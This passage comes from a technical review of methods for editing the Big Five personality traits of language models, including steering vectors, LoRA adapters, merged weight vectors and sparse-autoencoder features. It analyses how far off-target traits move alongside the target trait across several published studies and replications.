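| Compassionate, +2 (outgoing vector on) | +7.4 | Outgoing | +1.1 | 0.15 |
| Nervous, +2 | +83.8 | Careless | +15.4 | 0.18 |
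| Nervous, +1 | +32.6 | Inventive | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| Inventive, +1 | +25.1 | Nervous | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| Inventive, +1 | +25.1 | Careless | +0.7 | 0.03 |
| Outgoing, +1 | +39.6 | Compassionate | +0.2 | 0.01 |

These results cover six of the 20 off-diagonal cells, all from one model. The effects are consistently small, but some had little room to be large. Compassion starts at 90.8, so the outgoing vector could not have raised it by more than 9.2 points. Nervousness starts at 13.0 and could not have fallen far.

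The compassionate vector's own score is also limited by a ceiling. This can't explain the low ratio, since a ceiling on the target trait raises the ratio. But it means the test involves a very small increase in agreeableness, equivalent to 0.3 points on a 1–5 scale, and may not predict the effects of a large one.

Extraversion was also less sensitive to further steering because the outgoing vector was already on. The first unit of that vector raises extraversion by 39.6 points, but the second raises it by only 12.7. Any sociability in the compassionate vector would therefore have had about a third of its usual effect. On an otherwise unedited model, the ratio could be closer to 0.35 than to 0.11.

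Whether the rise in carelessness counts as small depends on the comparison. It is 18% of the rise in nervousness, but carelessness itself increases more than sixfold, from 2.8 to 18 out of 100. At α = 1, the ratio of the two rises is 24%, because nervousness has risen by only 32.6 points while carelessness is already halfway to its final value. A model that scores 18 is still mostly careful, but for a task where mistakes have serious consequences, the increase from 2.8 might matter more than the ratio.

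### "Approximately orthogonal" vectors

*PERSONA* describes its trait directions as approximately orthogonal (nearly perpendicular), but many of its own cosines don't fit that description. The cosine is +0.75 for calm and dependable (an angle of 41 degrees), +0.64 for outgoing and careless, and −0.71 for calm and careless. Bhandari and colleagues found a similar amount of overlap in their own vectors but described it as a shared subspace.

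*PERSONA* attributes the overlap to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. It argues that the overlap does little harm, and the nervousness test partly supports this. If the nervous and careless vectors are about equally long, a cosine of 0.60 means that one unit of the nervous vector contains 0.6 units of the careless one. A full unit of the careless vector raises carelessness by 81 points, so one might expect a side effect of around 50 points, but the measured effect was 7.7. Carelessness may respond sharply only above some threshold, but on this evidence a high cosine poorly predicts how far an off-target trait will move.

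The pairs with the highest cosines have not been tested. Calm and dependable both start above 93, so there is almost no room to raise either. But the calm vector at α = −1 lowers calmness from 96.1 to 54.8, and scoring dependability after that edit would be a much harder test. Outgoing and careless would be another useful pair to test, because Llama and Ministral disagreed only on extraversion and conscientiousness.

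### Other claims of separate control

Wang (2025), in *The Geometry of Persona*, also claims that personality traits occupy perpendicular directions, based on a model with only half a billion parameters. The system learns five directions for reading Big Five scores from the model's activations. Its training includes a penalty that grows as those directions depart from being perpendicular:

L = ‖WᵀW − I‖²

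W holds the five directions, and I is the identity matrix. The design therefore makes the directions independent, so their independence isn't a discovery about the model. Because the directions are perpendicular, a step along one changes only the system's reading of that trait, but the text might still change in other ways. The steering experiment uses a "villain" vector and scores the output for villainy and coherence. Wang reports no Big Five scores for steered text, so the paper has no evidence on whether the traits move together.

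Hoppe and colleagues measured off-target traits, but only after editing several traits at once. They presented their system, OCEAN Sliders, at ICML in 2026, claiming that users can adjust traits "without them interfering with each other". For each trait, they train a classifier to separate high-trait from low-trait activations and use its weights as the steering vector. The first classifier is trained on ordinary activations. Each later one is also trained on activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts, so its direction has to work even after the other edits.

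Simply making the vectors perpendicular didn't achieve the same thing. Hoppe and colleagues tried this and measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable and usually less fluent. At a steering strength of 1.5, perplexity exceeded 83 with both the original and the perpendicular vectors, compared with 18.65 with their own method.

For single-trait edits, the paper reports only the target trait's score. For two combinations of three edits each, it reports all five trait scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the Big Five Inventory with GPT-4 as the judge. Bold marks the target traits.

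| Trait | Unedited | Pessimistic profile | Sociable profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.40 | **3.50** | **3.20** |
| Conscientiousness | 4.33 | **3.56** | **3.30** |
| Extraversion | 3.50 | 3.50 | **4.15** |
| Agreeableness | 4.11 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Neuroticism | 2.62 | **3.25** | 2.72 |

The target traits moved by 0.63 to 1.20 points and the others by at most 0.11. Some side effects could have cancelled each other out. In the sociable profile, for instance, if the traits moved together, agreeableness would rise with extraversion but fall with openness and conscientiousness.

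The result for the pessimistic profile is harder to dismiss. In the C5 matrix for the same Llama model, raising neuroticism, lowering conscientiousness and lowering openness each reduce agreeableness. If those effects add up, combining the edits to reach the profile's three targets would lower agreeableness by about 0.7 points, but in the pessimistic profile it fell by only 0.11. Both teams built their vectors from BIG5-CHAT, so neither the model nor the training text explains the difference.

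The scores are somewhat noisy. Unedited neuroticism is 2.62 in this table and 2.88 in another from the same paper, a gap larger than any off-target change. Some answers also contain little information about the trait being scored. In one example, a model steered towards a different profile responds to the statement about having few artistic interests with "I'm a total diva", and the judge has to score that for openness. But a fall of 0.7 in agreeableness should have been visible across the nine questions for that trait.

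Hoppe and colleagues got a very different result when they merged three adapters to make the model more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. Agreeableness fell by 0.22 as intended, but extraversion fell by 0.12 instead of rising, and conscientiousness, which they had not meant to change, fell by 1.11.

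## The evidence from weight edits: the target trait usually moves most

The adapter merge that went wrong for Hoppe and colleagues combined three edits. When only one weight edit is made, the target trait usually moves most. In *Persona Cartography*, all ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed their target trait more than any other, according to the LLM judge, though they also affected other traits. The other main study, by Sun and colleagues, supports this much less strongly because it reports only the target trait's score after a single edit.

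The first benchmark for this kind of editing couldn't detect whether other traits moved with the target. *Editing Personality for Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether an edit changes the personality that a model's opinions on a topic convey. It covers only neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness, which the researchers chose partly because they are easy to tell apart. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same setup, in which a classifier gives each reply a single personality label and the evaluation measures the change in the target personality. Because each reply gets only one label, the classifier can't show that a reply became both more agreeable and less neurotic.

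### How the adapters learn a trait

Training in *Persona Cartography* starts from a constitution, a written description of the character the model should have. In outline, it describes the model as high in one trait, not low in that trait, and not varying on the other four. According to *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, a later project that reused these constitutions, each full version has 12 first-person statements, two for each of the six facets, or narrower traits, that make up a Big Five trait, and the self-reflection stage uses a shorter version of about 400 words.

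The instruction to leave the other traits alone is hard to follow when the facets overlap. One statement for low conscientiousness describes the model as "unprepared, ineffective, self-doubting". Self-doubt is included because self-efficacy is a facet of conscientiousness, but a judge could just as well count it as neuroticism. The same constitution defines low conscientiousness partly as flexibility and spontaneity, which sound like openness. So the description of the target trait already includes some change in other traits, and better training wouldn't remove it.

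The teacher model that writes the matching and opposing replies is GLM-4.5-Air. The adapter learns from each pair by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the matching (chosen) reply y₊ more probable relative to the opposing (rejected) reply y₋. In its standard form, the loss for a prompt x is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change in probability. Because the loss depends on the difference between the two replies, training does not consistently push the model toward or away from a quality they share, such as politeness.

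In the character-training method that the researchers adapted, the teacher writes only the chosen reply, and the rejected one comes from the model in training. They found that a teacher-written rejected reply gave cleaner trait directions and lower correlations, and helped amplifiers and suppressors push in opposite directions. They offer this as an observation from practice, but a little algebra suggests why it would happen. Let t be the teacher's usual style, s the usual style of the model in training, and h whatever a high-trait constitution adds. With mixed pairs, the two adapters learn

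amplifier: (t + h) − s  suppressor: (t − h) − s

Both contain t − s, so every adapter would make Llama write more like GLM. If GLM wrote more warmly than Llama, all ten adapters would tend to raise agreeableness. When the teacher writes both replies, the amplifier learns (t + h) − (t − h) = 2h and the suppressor learns −2h, so the difference in style between GLM and Llama no longer affects either adapter.

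Any links between traits in the teacher's own writing remain in h. If GLM writes its extraverts as warm and its introverts as cold, for example, h includes warmth. The researchers list this as one possible cause of the remaining side effects. They also trained adapters with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and got essentially the same results, so a quirk of GLM is an unlikely explanation. But both models learned from human writing and could easily share the same associations.

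The self-reflection stage, which also includes conversations between the model and itself, trains the model to describe itself as high or low in the trait. This stage has no rejected replies, so any links between traits in Llama's own portrayals don't cancel out here either.

### What the ten adapters changed

*Persona Cartography* plots the judge's scores on a scale where 0 means no change, 100% means a trait is at its maximum and −100% means it is at its minimum. On this scale, each adapter changes its target trait most, so all 40 off-target co-movement ratios are below 1 in absolute value. By contrast, in the steering experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, the largest off-target change matched or exceeded the target change in eight of ten cases.

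However, an adapter could pass this test with a ratio of 0.9. The percentages may also make some adapters look better than they are. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) notes that the original plot has no stated reference for 100%. Suppose 100% is the distance from the unedited score to the end of the judge's scale. Llama's openness starts 2 points below the top, so a rise of 1 point counts as 50%. For a trait that starts in the middle, with 4 points of room, a rise of 1.5 points counts as 38%. Openness would then have moved most by percentage but less in points. The replication used this kind of scale on Qwen3.5-4B, where the target trait moved most in seven or eight of ten edits, depending on how the researchers built the edits.

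The researchers ran the full set of tests only on Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model, so the evidence on what edited models write, as opposed to which answers they pick, comes from that model alone. They also trained the adapters on two Qwen3 models (8B and 32B) and three Gemma 3 models (4B, 12B and 27B), but measured those models' traits only with the TRAIT multiple-choice test. They report that, across all six models, increasing an adapter's scale moved its target trait fairly steadily in one direction, and that adapters combined approximately additively. Both findings could hold even if another trait moved more than the target. For example, an adapter trained to raise extraversion could do so steadily while raising agreeableness even faster.

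In another experiment from the same study, the researchers simulated 2,500 conversations between Llama and a variety of users, gave Llama a 72-item questionnaire after each one, and looked for answers that varied together. They found four factors, which they call tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. They then trained an amplifier and a suppressor for initiative. The amplifier raised initiative and the suppressor worked less well, but both reduced epistemic caution. Subtracting the suppressor's result from the amplifier's would have cancelled at least part of that reduction, so a study that reported only the difference could miss it.

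### Two adapters at once

When the researchers gave Llama a conscientiousness-suppressing adapter and an extraversion-amplifying adapter together, each target trait ended up close to its level with its own adapter alone. The combination had roughly the same effect on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism as the single adapters, but the researchers found these interactions harder to predict.

This was probably an easy pair to combine. If both scores stay near their single-adapter levels, neither adapter can have much effect on the other's target, unless the effects cancel out. In the C5 steering matrix for Llama, the extraversion edit barely changed conscientiousness. Agreeableness and neuroticism would be a much harder pair, since steering either one moved the other by about 3 points.

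The researchers combined the openness and neuroticism amplifiers at a range of scales, including negative ones, and found that the judge's scores for the two traits changed relatively independently. The steering results in *PERSONA* were similar. The strong link between these traits in the C5 matrix may therefore come from very strong edits, or from a judge that had to score neuroticism from answers about openness.

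When Llama was given one adapter per trait, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was much more likely to fall once the five scales added up to more than about 2. Sun and colleagues found a similar limit for their edits to the same model, whose ability to follow instructions fell when the strengths added up to more than 2.0. Cancelling a side effect with a second edit adds to this total, which leaves less room for other edits. The effects of combined edits can also stop adding up at strengths well below those that damage the model. *Behaviour and interventions*, a summary of tests on Qwen3.5-4B, reports that mixtures of trait edits missed the additive prediction by about half the size of the predicted effect, because effects added up when the edits reinforced each other but not when they opposed each other.

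### Vectors made from whole fine-tuned models

Sun and colleagues made their weight-difference vectors from ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each trait pole. They trained each copy on 10,000 BIG5-CHAT dialogues using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies. This training doesn't contrast the examples with rejected replies, so any feature the BIG5-CHAT replies share can end up in all ten vectors.

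The edits had large effects on their target traits. Agreeableness fell from 4.24 to 1.33 on a 1–5 scale in the low-agreeableness copy, and neuroticism rose from 2.57 to 4.38 in the high-neuroticism copy. When the team added a single vector at strengths from 0.1 to 2, the correlation between its strength and the target trait's score was above 0.9.

The paper gives no off-target scores for these single edits in its main text or appendix tables, but a few remarks and samples hint at side effects. It warns that raising neuroticism too far can make the model's tone slightly aggressive, which fits the link between neuroticism and low agreeableness in the steering results. In another example, a model playing Beethoven was asked whether he was ever shy. The original model admitted to shyness, but after the high-extraversion vector was added, the model denied it and called himself a genius, which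 is more outgoing but also less modest.

Merging five vectors gave weaker control over each trait. The team built 128 models, covering all 32 combinations of high and low poles at four strengths from 0.1 to 0.4. The correlation between a vector's strength and its trait's score averaged 0.575. A method called DaRE raised this to 0.646. It sets a random half of the changes in each vector to zero and doubles the rest, so the vectors overlap in fewer places. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DaRE raised the average from 0.548 to 0.613.

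Sun and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation to overlap between the vectors, which have cosines above 0.3. The improvement with DaRE supports this. But a correlation also falls when the range of strengths shrinks, even if the vectors work as before. For example, if low-trait vectors count as negative strengths and a single vector has a correlation of 0.95 over strengths from −2 to 2, the same slope and scatter would give a correlation of about 0.57 over strengths from −0.4 to 0.4. The drop is therefore weak evidence that merging caused interference.

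The merged models do put a loose limit on the side effects. Every combination of poles occurs equally often, so if the agreeableness vector also raises conscientiousness, this appears as scatter in the conscientiousness scores. Suppose that the four other vectors cause all the scatter in a trait's score, each with the same co-movement ratio q. Then

r² = 1 / (1 + 4q²)

With r = 0.575, the ratio q is 0.71. Random variation must cause some of the scatter, so the typical ratio is probably lower. The data from Sun and colleagues are therefore compatible with small side effects and with large ones, such as those in the steering experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, where off-target traits moved 69% as far as the target.

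### What happens when the vectors are subtracted

If a vector contained only its trait, subtracting the high-trait vector should lower the trait's score and subtracting the low-trait vector should raise it. All ten scores fell below those of the unedited model, although Sun and colleagues write that the scores moved in both directions as expected. Subtracting the low-trait vector only left the score higher than subtracting the high-trait vector did. The last two columns below are calculated from the first three.

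| Trait | Unedited | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted | Average fall | Half the gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.23 |

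A shared component would produce this pattern. Split the two vectors for a trait into a part c that they share and a part h in which they are opposites:

φ_high = c + h  φ_low = c − h

Subtracting them gives −c − h and −c + h. Both remove c, so if removing c lowers the score, the score falls in both cases, and h only determines which fall is larger. The average fall estimates the effect of removing c, and half the difference between the two falls estimates the effect of h. For every trait except extraversion, removing c had at least twice the effect of h.

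The cosines also point to a large shared component. If the two vectors are equally long, their cosine is

cos = (|c|² − |h|²) / (|c|² + |h|²)

At a cosine of 0.3, c accounts for 65% of each vector's squared length, and the remaining 35% distinguishes a high-trait vector from its low-trait counterpart.

The edited models' replies suggest that c contains a general tendency to talk like a person. After subtraction, the replies included disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", although the prompt told the model to imagine being a real person. Training on BIG5-CHAT makes a model talk more like a person, so subtracting any of the ten vectors probably makes it talk less like one. A judge has little reason to score such replies high for curiosity, warmth or worry. Sun and colleagues give much the same explanation, that all ten vectors share conversational structures and emotional expression.

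If so, subtracting the extraversion vector should also lower the other four scores. Nobody has reported this test, but it would help to distinguish two explanations of why the traits move together. A shared component like this one would lower all five scores, whereas the social axis that Bhandari and colleagues propose would raise neuroticism as the other four fall.

The simple sum doesn't fully explain the results, though. If c had equal and opposite effects when added and subtracted, adding it would raise all five scores. In the fine-tuned copies, the average of the high-trait and low-trait changes should equal the effect of c. That average is +0.42 for extraversion and +0.72 for neuroticism, but −0.71 for openness, −0.20 for conscientiousness and −1.23 for agreeableness. A ceiling explains part of the difference, since openness and agreeableness start at 4.24 and can rise by only 0.76.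 The unedited model may also already talk enough like a person that more training in this adds little, whereas removing the ability badly hurts its performance.

Inversion worked better in *Persona Cartography*. On Gemma-3-27B, multiplying the neuroticism amplifier by −1 had a similar effect to using the suppressor, and the inverted suppressor acted like the amplifier. On Llama, every amplifier has a negative cosine with its own suppressor, so h is larger than c if the two are about equally long. The two projects differ in too many ways to credit the teacher-written pairs alone for this. *Persona Cartography* does offer a closer comparison, in which amplifiers and suppressors lay on opposite sides of the unedited model along the first four principal components. The researchers didn't see this in adapters trained without teacher-written pairs.

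### How far weight geometry can be trusted

The ten Llama adapters may still share something. In a principal component analysis of the adapters and the unedited model, the tenth and smallest component cleanly separated the unedited model from all ten adapters. The researchers wondered whether this was a bias from the training method and tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along that component, but the adapters lost their traits.

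The separation doesn't require a shared bias. Suppose ten adapters have equal length r and are all perpendicular to one another, so they share no bias. Each still has the same coordinate, r/√10, in the direction of their average, while the unedited model is at 0. The variance of the eleven points is r²/121 in that direction and r²/11 in every direction perpendicular to it within the space they span. The component with the least variance would therefore separate the unedited model from the adapters perfectly.

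Adapters that overlap little can still do the same thing. persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters* are four neuroticism amplifiers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on identical data with different random seeds. The average cosine between them is about 0.12. LoRA training starts from random matrices, so two runs can learn the same behaviour through different changes to the weights. So two traits could move together in the generated text even if their adapters were almost perpendicular.

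Averages can also hide overlap between traits. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* compares 100 single-trait adapters. Adapters for different broad factors had an average cosine of 0.095, which fell to −0.014 once the researchers removed the component common to all the adapters. This low average doesn't establish that the factors are independent, because it mixes pairs from matching poles with pairs from opposite poles, and positive and negative cosines can cancel. In the same sweep, the main component of variation separated positive poles from negative ones much more sharply than it separated the factors. The researchers interpret this component as a general factor of personality, similar to the one psychologists have proposed for people.

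## Does the pattern depend on how the edit is made?

The studies so far differ in their models, training texts and judges as well as their editing methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the method. A September 2026 project comes closer by editing each trait of a single model, Qwen3.5-4B, in four ways and scoring every version with the same 24 open-ended prompts and the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its results, the side effects depend more on how the researchers describe the trait than on how they apply the edit.

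The scores appear in *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)*, a project record with no named author. It uses few prompts and deserves less weight than a signed paper. But unlike the published comparisons of editing methods, it gives all five trait scores for every edit.

### Four versions of each edit

Three of the versions use adapters for single adjectives. The project trained one adapter for each of 100 adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg selected as markers of the Big Five, such as *creative* for high openness and *unkind* for low agreeableness. Most traits have ten adjectives for each pole. The remaining version uses *Persona Cartography*'s descriptions of whole traits.

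| Version | How it works | Edits in which the target moves most |
|---|---|---|
| Merged adjectives | Subtracts the average low-pole adapter from the average high-pole adapter and adds the result to the model at strength 2 or −2 | 8 of 10 |
| Averaged adjectives | Tests the adapters one at a time and averages their scores for each pole | 7 of 10 |
| Two-stage adjectives | Does the same after a second, self-reflection stage of training | 8 of 10 |
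| Dedicated adapters | Trains one adapter per pole on a description of the whole trait | 8 of 10 |

In every version, the description for each adapter also included an instruction to keep everything else about the model at its normal baseline. This report uses "openness" for the fifth trait, which the project calls Intellect, Goldberg's own label (see *Methods* in Personality in weight space).

The judge scores each trait from 1 to 7, and the project converts the changes into a share of the room left on that scale. If the unedited model scores b and the edited model scores x, then

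rise: 100 × (x − b) / (7 − b)  fall: 100 × (x − b) / (b − 1)

A score of +50 means the trait rose halfway to the top of the scale, and −50 means it fell halfway to the bottom. Bold marks the target trait in these selected rows.

| Edit | Version | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise extraversion | Merged | −7 | −9 | **+50** | −13 | −1 |
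| | Averaged | −11 | −19 | **+24** | −12 | −11 |
| | Two-stage | −10 | −19 | **+30** | −18 | −12 |
| | Dedicated | −28 | −35 | **+64** | +39 | −12 |
| Lower emotional stability | Merged | −16 | −35 | −12 | −45 | **−57** |
| | Averaged | −10 | −18 | −9 | −11 | **−25** |
| | Two-stage | −13 | −25 | −14 | −17 | **−32** |
| | Dedicated | −16 | −22 | −12 | 0 | **−26** |
| Lower conscientiousness | Merged | −49 | **−73** | +7 | +6 | −32 |
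| | Dedicated | −27 | **−48** | −20 | −7 | −33 |
| Lower openness | Merged | **−50** | −42 | −6 | −10 | −12 |
| | Dedicated | **−23** | −13 | −4 | −16 | −5 |

The percentage scale makes some edits look more selective than they are, because it measures each change as a share of the room left in that direction. Unedited Qwen scores about 5.5 for openness and 5.6 for conscientiousness, so a one-point rise in openness counts as 67% but a one-point fall in conscientiousness counts as only 22%. The dedicated extraversion amplifier raises extraversion by 1.8 points and lowers conscientiousness by 1.6, but these similar changes count as 64% and 35%.

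Converting every row back into points changes the counts. The merged edits still move their target trait more than any other in eight of ten cases, but the dedicated adapters do so in only six, the averaged adjectives in five, and the two-stage adjectives in four (with two near-ties). A scale in points has the opposite bias, because it penalises amplifiers whose target starts near the ceiling. Still, the agreement between 8, 7, 8 and 8 depends heavily on the choice of scale.

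### The trait's description matters more than the technique

The four versions make it possible to change one part of an edit at a time. The table below compares the other versions with the averaged adjectives. Each comparison uses the amplifier's effect minus the suppressor's, in points, for every pair of traits, and shows whether the off-target trait moved in the same direction in both versions.

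| Compared with averaged adjectives | What differs | Off-target changes with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage adjectives | A second stage of training | 20 of 20 |
| Merged adjectives | Combining the weights, and a stronger edit | 14 of 19 (one change is zero) |
| Dedicated adapters | A description of the whole trait | 9 of 20 |

Two sets of adapters share a training objective, teacher model and base model but use different descriptions of the traits. Their side effects match in direction no more often than chance, which would give about 10 matches in 20 cases. By comparison, when Bhandari and colleagues used the same method on Llama and Ministral, the signs agreed in 14 of 16 cells.

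The comparison favours the first two rows, because the merged and two-stage versions reuse the reference adapters and so share their random errors. Each dedicated score comes from one adapter, one random seed and 24 replies, and some of the changes are tiny. In *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, repeat judgements of the same replies correlated at 0.73 for extraversion and 0.90 for conscientiousness, so the judge adds some noise too.

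The biggest disagreements have plausible causes, though. All three adjective versions of the extraversion amplifier lower agreeableness by 12% to 18%, while the dedicated one raises it by 39%. The facets in *Persona Cartography*'s descriptions apparently come from the NEO inventory, a standard personality test that places warmth under extraversion. In Goldberg's list, *warm* is a marker of agreeableness. A model that learns the NEO definition of extraversion should therefore become friendlier as it becomes more outgoing.

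Descriptions probably also explain part of the difference for emotional stability. Goldberg's adjectives for the low pole include *irritable* and *jealous*, which can describe an unpleasant person as well as an anxious one. The dedicated adapter leaves agreeableness unchanged, and its nearest neighbour among the adjective adapters is *fearful*.

The technique also matters here. Agreeableness falls 0.44 times as far as emotional stability with the averaged adjectives and 0.79 times as far with the merged ones, although both use the same adapters. One reason is that merging subtracts the high-pole adapters, such as *relaxed*. Those adapters raise agreeableness by 10% on average, so subtracting them should lower it. If the effects were additive, this would raise the ratio to about 0.59. The rest of the increase may occur because the merged edit is stronger.

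The effect of lowering extraversion on emotional stability also depends on the description. The dedicated extraversion suppressor lowers extraversion by 21% but raises emotional stability by 27%. The adjective versions of the same edit *lower* emotional stability by 10% to 23%. The adjective adapter closest to the dedicated one is *unexcitable*, which Goldberg lists under emotional stability. So a model can become introverted by becoming more placid or more timid, with opposite effects on emotional stability.

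### A side effect that appears in every version

*OCEAN dials replication* describes suppressors as "dirtier" than amplifiers because they pull conscientiousness and openness down together. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unsigned draft from the same project, calls this pair the competence bundle. Suppressors lower the two traits more than amplifiers do in the merged version, but less in the dedicated version. Excluding each edit's own target, the average drop in the merged version is 30% for suppressors and 12% for amplifiers. In the dedicated version, it is 14% for suppressors and 23% for amplifiers.

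Across the four matrices, conscientiousness and openness fall whenever another trait is edited, whether the edit raises or lowers that trait. This holds in all 64 cells where they are off-target traits.

If two traits were linked, reversing the edit to one would normally reverse the change in the other. When scores fall whether the edit raises or lowers the edited trait, the fall looks more like a general side effect of editing. Unedited Qwen writes organised, informative replies, which a judge can reasonably score high on both traits, and almost any strong character makes the replies less organised and informative. High starting scores also contribute, because random disturbance can lower them more easily than raise them.

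Among the averaged adjectives, the high-pole and low-pole adapters for emotional stability lower conscientiousness by similar amounts, 0.74 and 0.83 points. The merged edit is built from the difference between them, so this shared effect should mostly cancel. Instead, conscientiousness falls by 1.6 points when the edit lowers emotional stability and by about 0.6 when the edit raises it. The strength of the merge seems to cause a new side effect, whatever the two adapters have in common.

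The averaged conscientiousness amplifier leaves conscientiousness unchanged because the individual adjective adapters are poor at raising it. The project first attributed this result to the unedited model's high score, but later edits showed that the trait had room to rise. The dedicated amplifier raised it by 35%, and the merged amplifier, built from the same adjective adapters, raised it by 58%.

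The second training stage mainly changed the size of the effects. It moved eight of the ten target traits further in the intended direction, and no off-target score changed by more than about 10 percentage points. According to the draft, this stage also gives every adapter a shared push towards first-person speech in character. Adding that shared direction to the unedited model changed its reply from a set of suggested messages to a first-person account of "a sharp tug in my chest". A judge could easily read this change in voice as emotional instability, so scores could move together for reasons unrelated to the edited trait.

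### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same models

Published comparisons of methods are better documented but say much less about off-target traits. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared prompting with example replies, LoRA fine-tuning and activation steering. They used a classifier to measure how much more often the model showed the target trait after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the changes for Gemma-2-2B, the only model for which they report steering results:

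| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Steering | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

A fair test of side effects has to match the strength of the edits. Steering moves conscientiousness about a third as far as the other two methods, so it could appear to have fewer side effects just because its edit is weaker. Steering also learned from both high-trait and low-trait examples, while the other two methods learned only from high-trait ones.

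Handa and colleagues report no off-target trait scores, but they did run into an overlap. Their openness vector contained patterns of conscientiousness, and they tried to purify it. They kept only clear examples of openness, computed a second vector from the difference between open and conscientious text, and combined the two:

v = normalise(v_openness + v_openness−conscientiousness)

The second vector points away from conscientiousness, so adding the right amount removes an unwanted rise in that trait, but adding too much would make the model careless. On Qwen, the dedicated openness amplifier lowers conscientiousness by 35% without this purification, which would make the side effect worse. On Gemma, steering raised openness by only 0.10 even after purification.

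The methods differ most clearly in how much they damage the model's general abilities. Steering Gemma towards conscientiousness lowered its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by 0.43, while prompting lowered it by 0.07 and fine-tuning raised it by 0.01. Steering towards agreeableness lowered accuracy by 0.45. Errors on that scale would probably reduce a judge's score for conscientiousness too, and the damage would then appear in a cross-trait matrix as a link between traits.

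In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li and colleagues asked a different question, which was how closely the correlations between a model's traits resemble those in people. They compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO on Llama-3 models, using about 619,000 people's answers to a 120-item questionnaire as the human reference. They measured the distance between the two tables of correlations as

d = √Σ(r_model − r_human)²

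The distance between the tables, where 0 means they are identical, was 2.10 for prompting, 2.06 for DPO and 1.55 for SFT. Spread over the 20 off-diagonal cells, a typical correlation was off by 0.47, 0.46 and 0.35, respectively. The match was worst for neuroticism.

So the training objective matters, but the result doesn't show that SFT has human-like side effects. If the human correlations are typically about 0.35 in size, a model with uncorrelated traits would also have a distance of about 1.6 from them. The trained models also received an instruction naming the trait and its level, so their scores reflect both training and prompting.

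Human-like correlations would in fact imply rather small side effects. Suppose that a researcher raises and lowers each trait by the same amount, that every off-target trait follows with a co-movement ratio of size q, and that the researcher then correlates two traits across the ten edited models. With neuroticism reversed, the correlation is

r = (2q + 3q²) / (1 + 4q²)

A ratio of 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.45, similar to the higher correlations between traits in people. A ratio of 0.7, close to the average in the steering matrices from Bhandari and colleagues, gives 0.97. If models behaved like that, their traits would be far more strongly correlated than human traits are.

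### Steering with a single internal feature

A more selective technique might avoid the overlap altogether. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Zhang and colleagues generated 500 pairs of sentences per trait with the same situation and opposite reactions, looked for features active in one half but not the other, and kept those that also changed the model's writing. They then steered with one feature:

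v = α φ W

W is the direction the autoencoder learned for the feature, φ is the feature's highest activation during training, and α is +5 or −5. The comparison covers an ordinary steering vector and a prompting method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each score is the percentage of valid answers on the TRAIT test in which the model chose a high-trait option after an upward or downward edit.

| Target trait | Unedited | Steering vector, up / down | Prompting, up / down | Single feature, up / down |
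|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 52 | 61 / 35 | 62 / 40 | 54 / 52 |
| Conscientiousness | 87 | 72 / 76 | 86 / 82 | 90 / 83 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 30 / 14 | 57 / 21 | 66 / 40 |
| Agreeableness | 71 | 81 / 42 | 76 / 61 | 78 / 63 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 93 / 13 | 22 / 13 | 44 / 10 |

Zhang and colleagues give only target scores here, so the table can't show whether single features have smaller side effects on the other four traits. The ordinary vectors do disturb the model in ways unrelated to the target. Those for conscientiousness and extraversion lower their own trait whether they are meant to raise it or reduce it. The 93% for neuroticism was calculated from only the 14% of answers that were usable, because the model often kept repeating that it felt stuck. With single features, at least 94% of answers stayed usable. However, the openness feature moved its target by only 3 points between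 the two directions, which leaves little room for side effects to appear.

Other results from the study suggest that single features do affect other traits. The team tested the steered models on social tasks, several of which involve behaviour associated with another trait. Turning up the extraversion feature lowered goal regulation from 39% to 29% and detail management from 50% to 41%, both of which depend on conscientiousness. Turning up the neuroticism feature lowered responsibility management from 57% to 43% and trust from 61% to 46%, but raised social warmth from 50% to 56%. The sample is selective because the team chose these tasks as characteristic, and some of the tasks have few questions.

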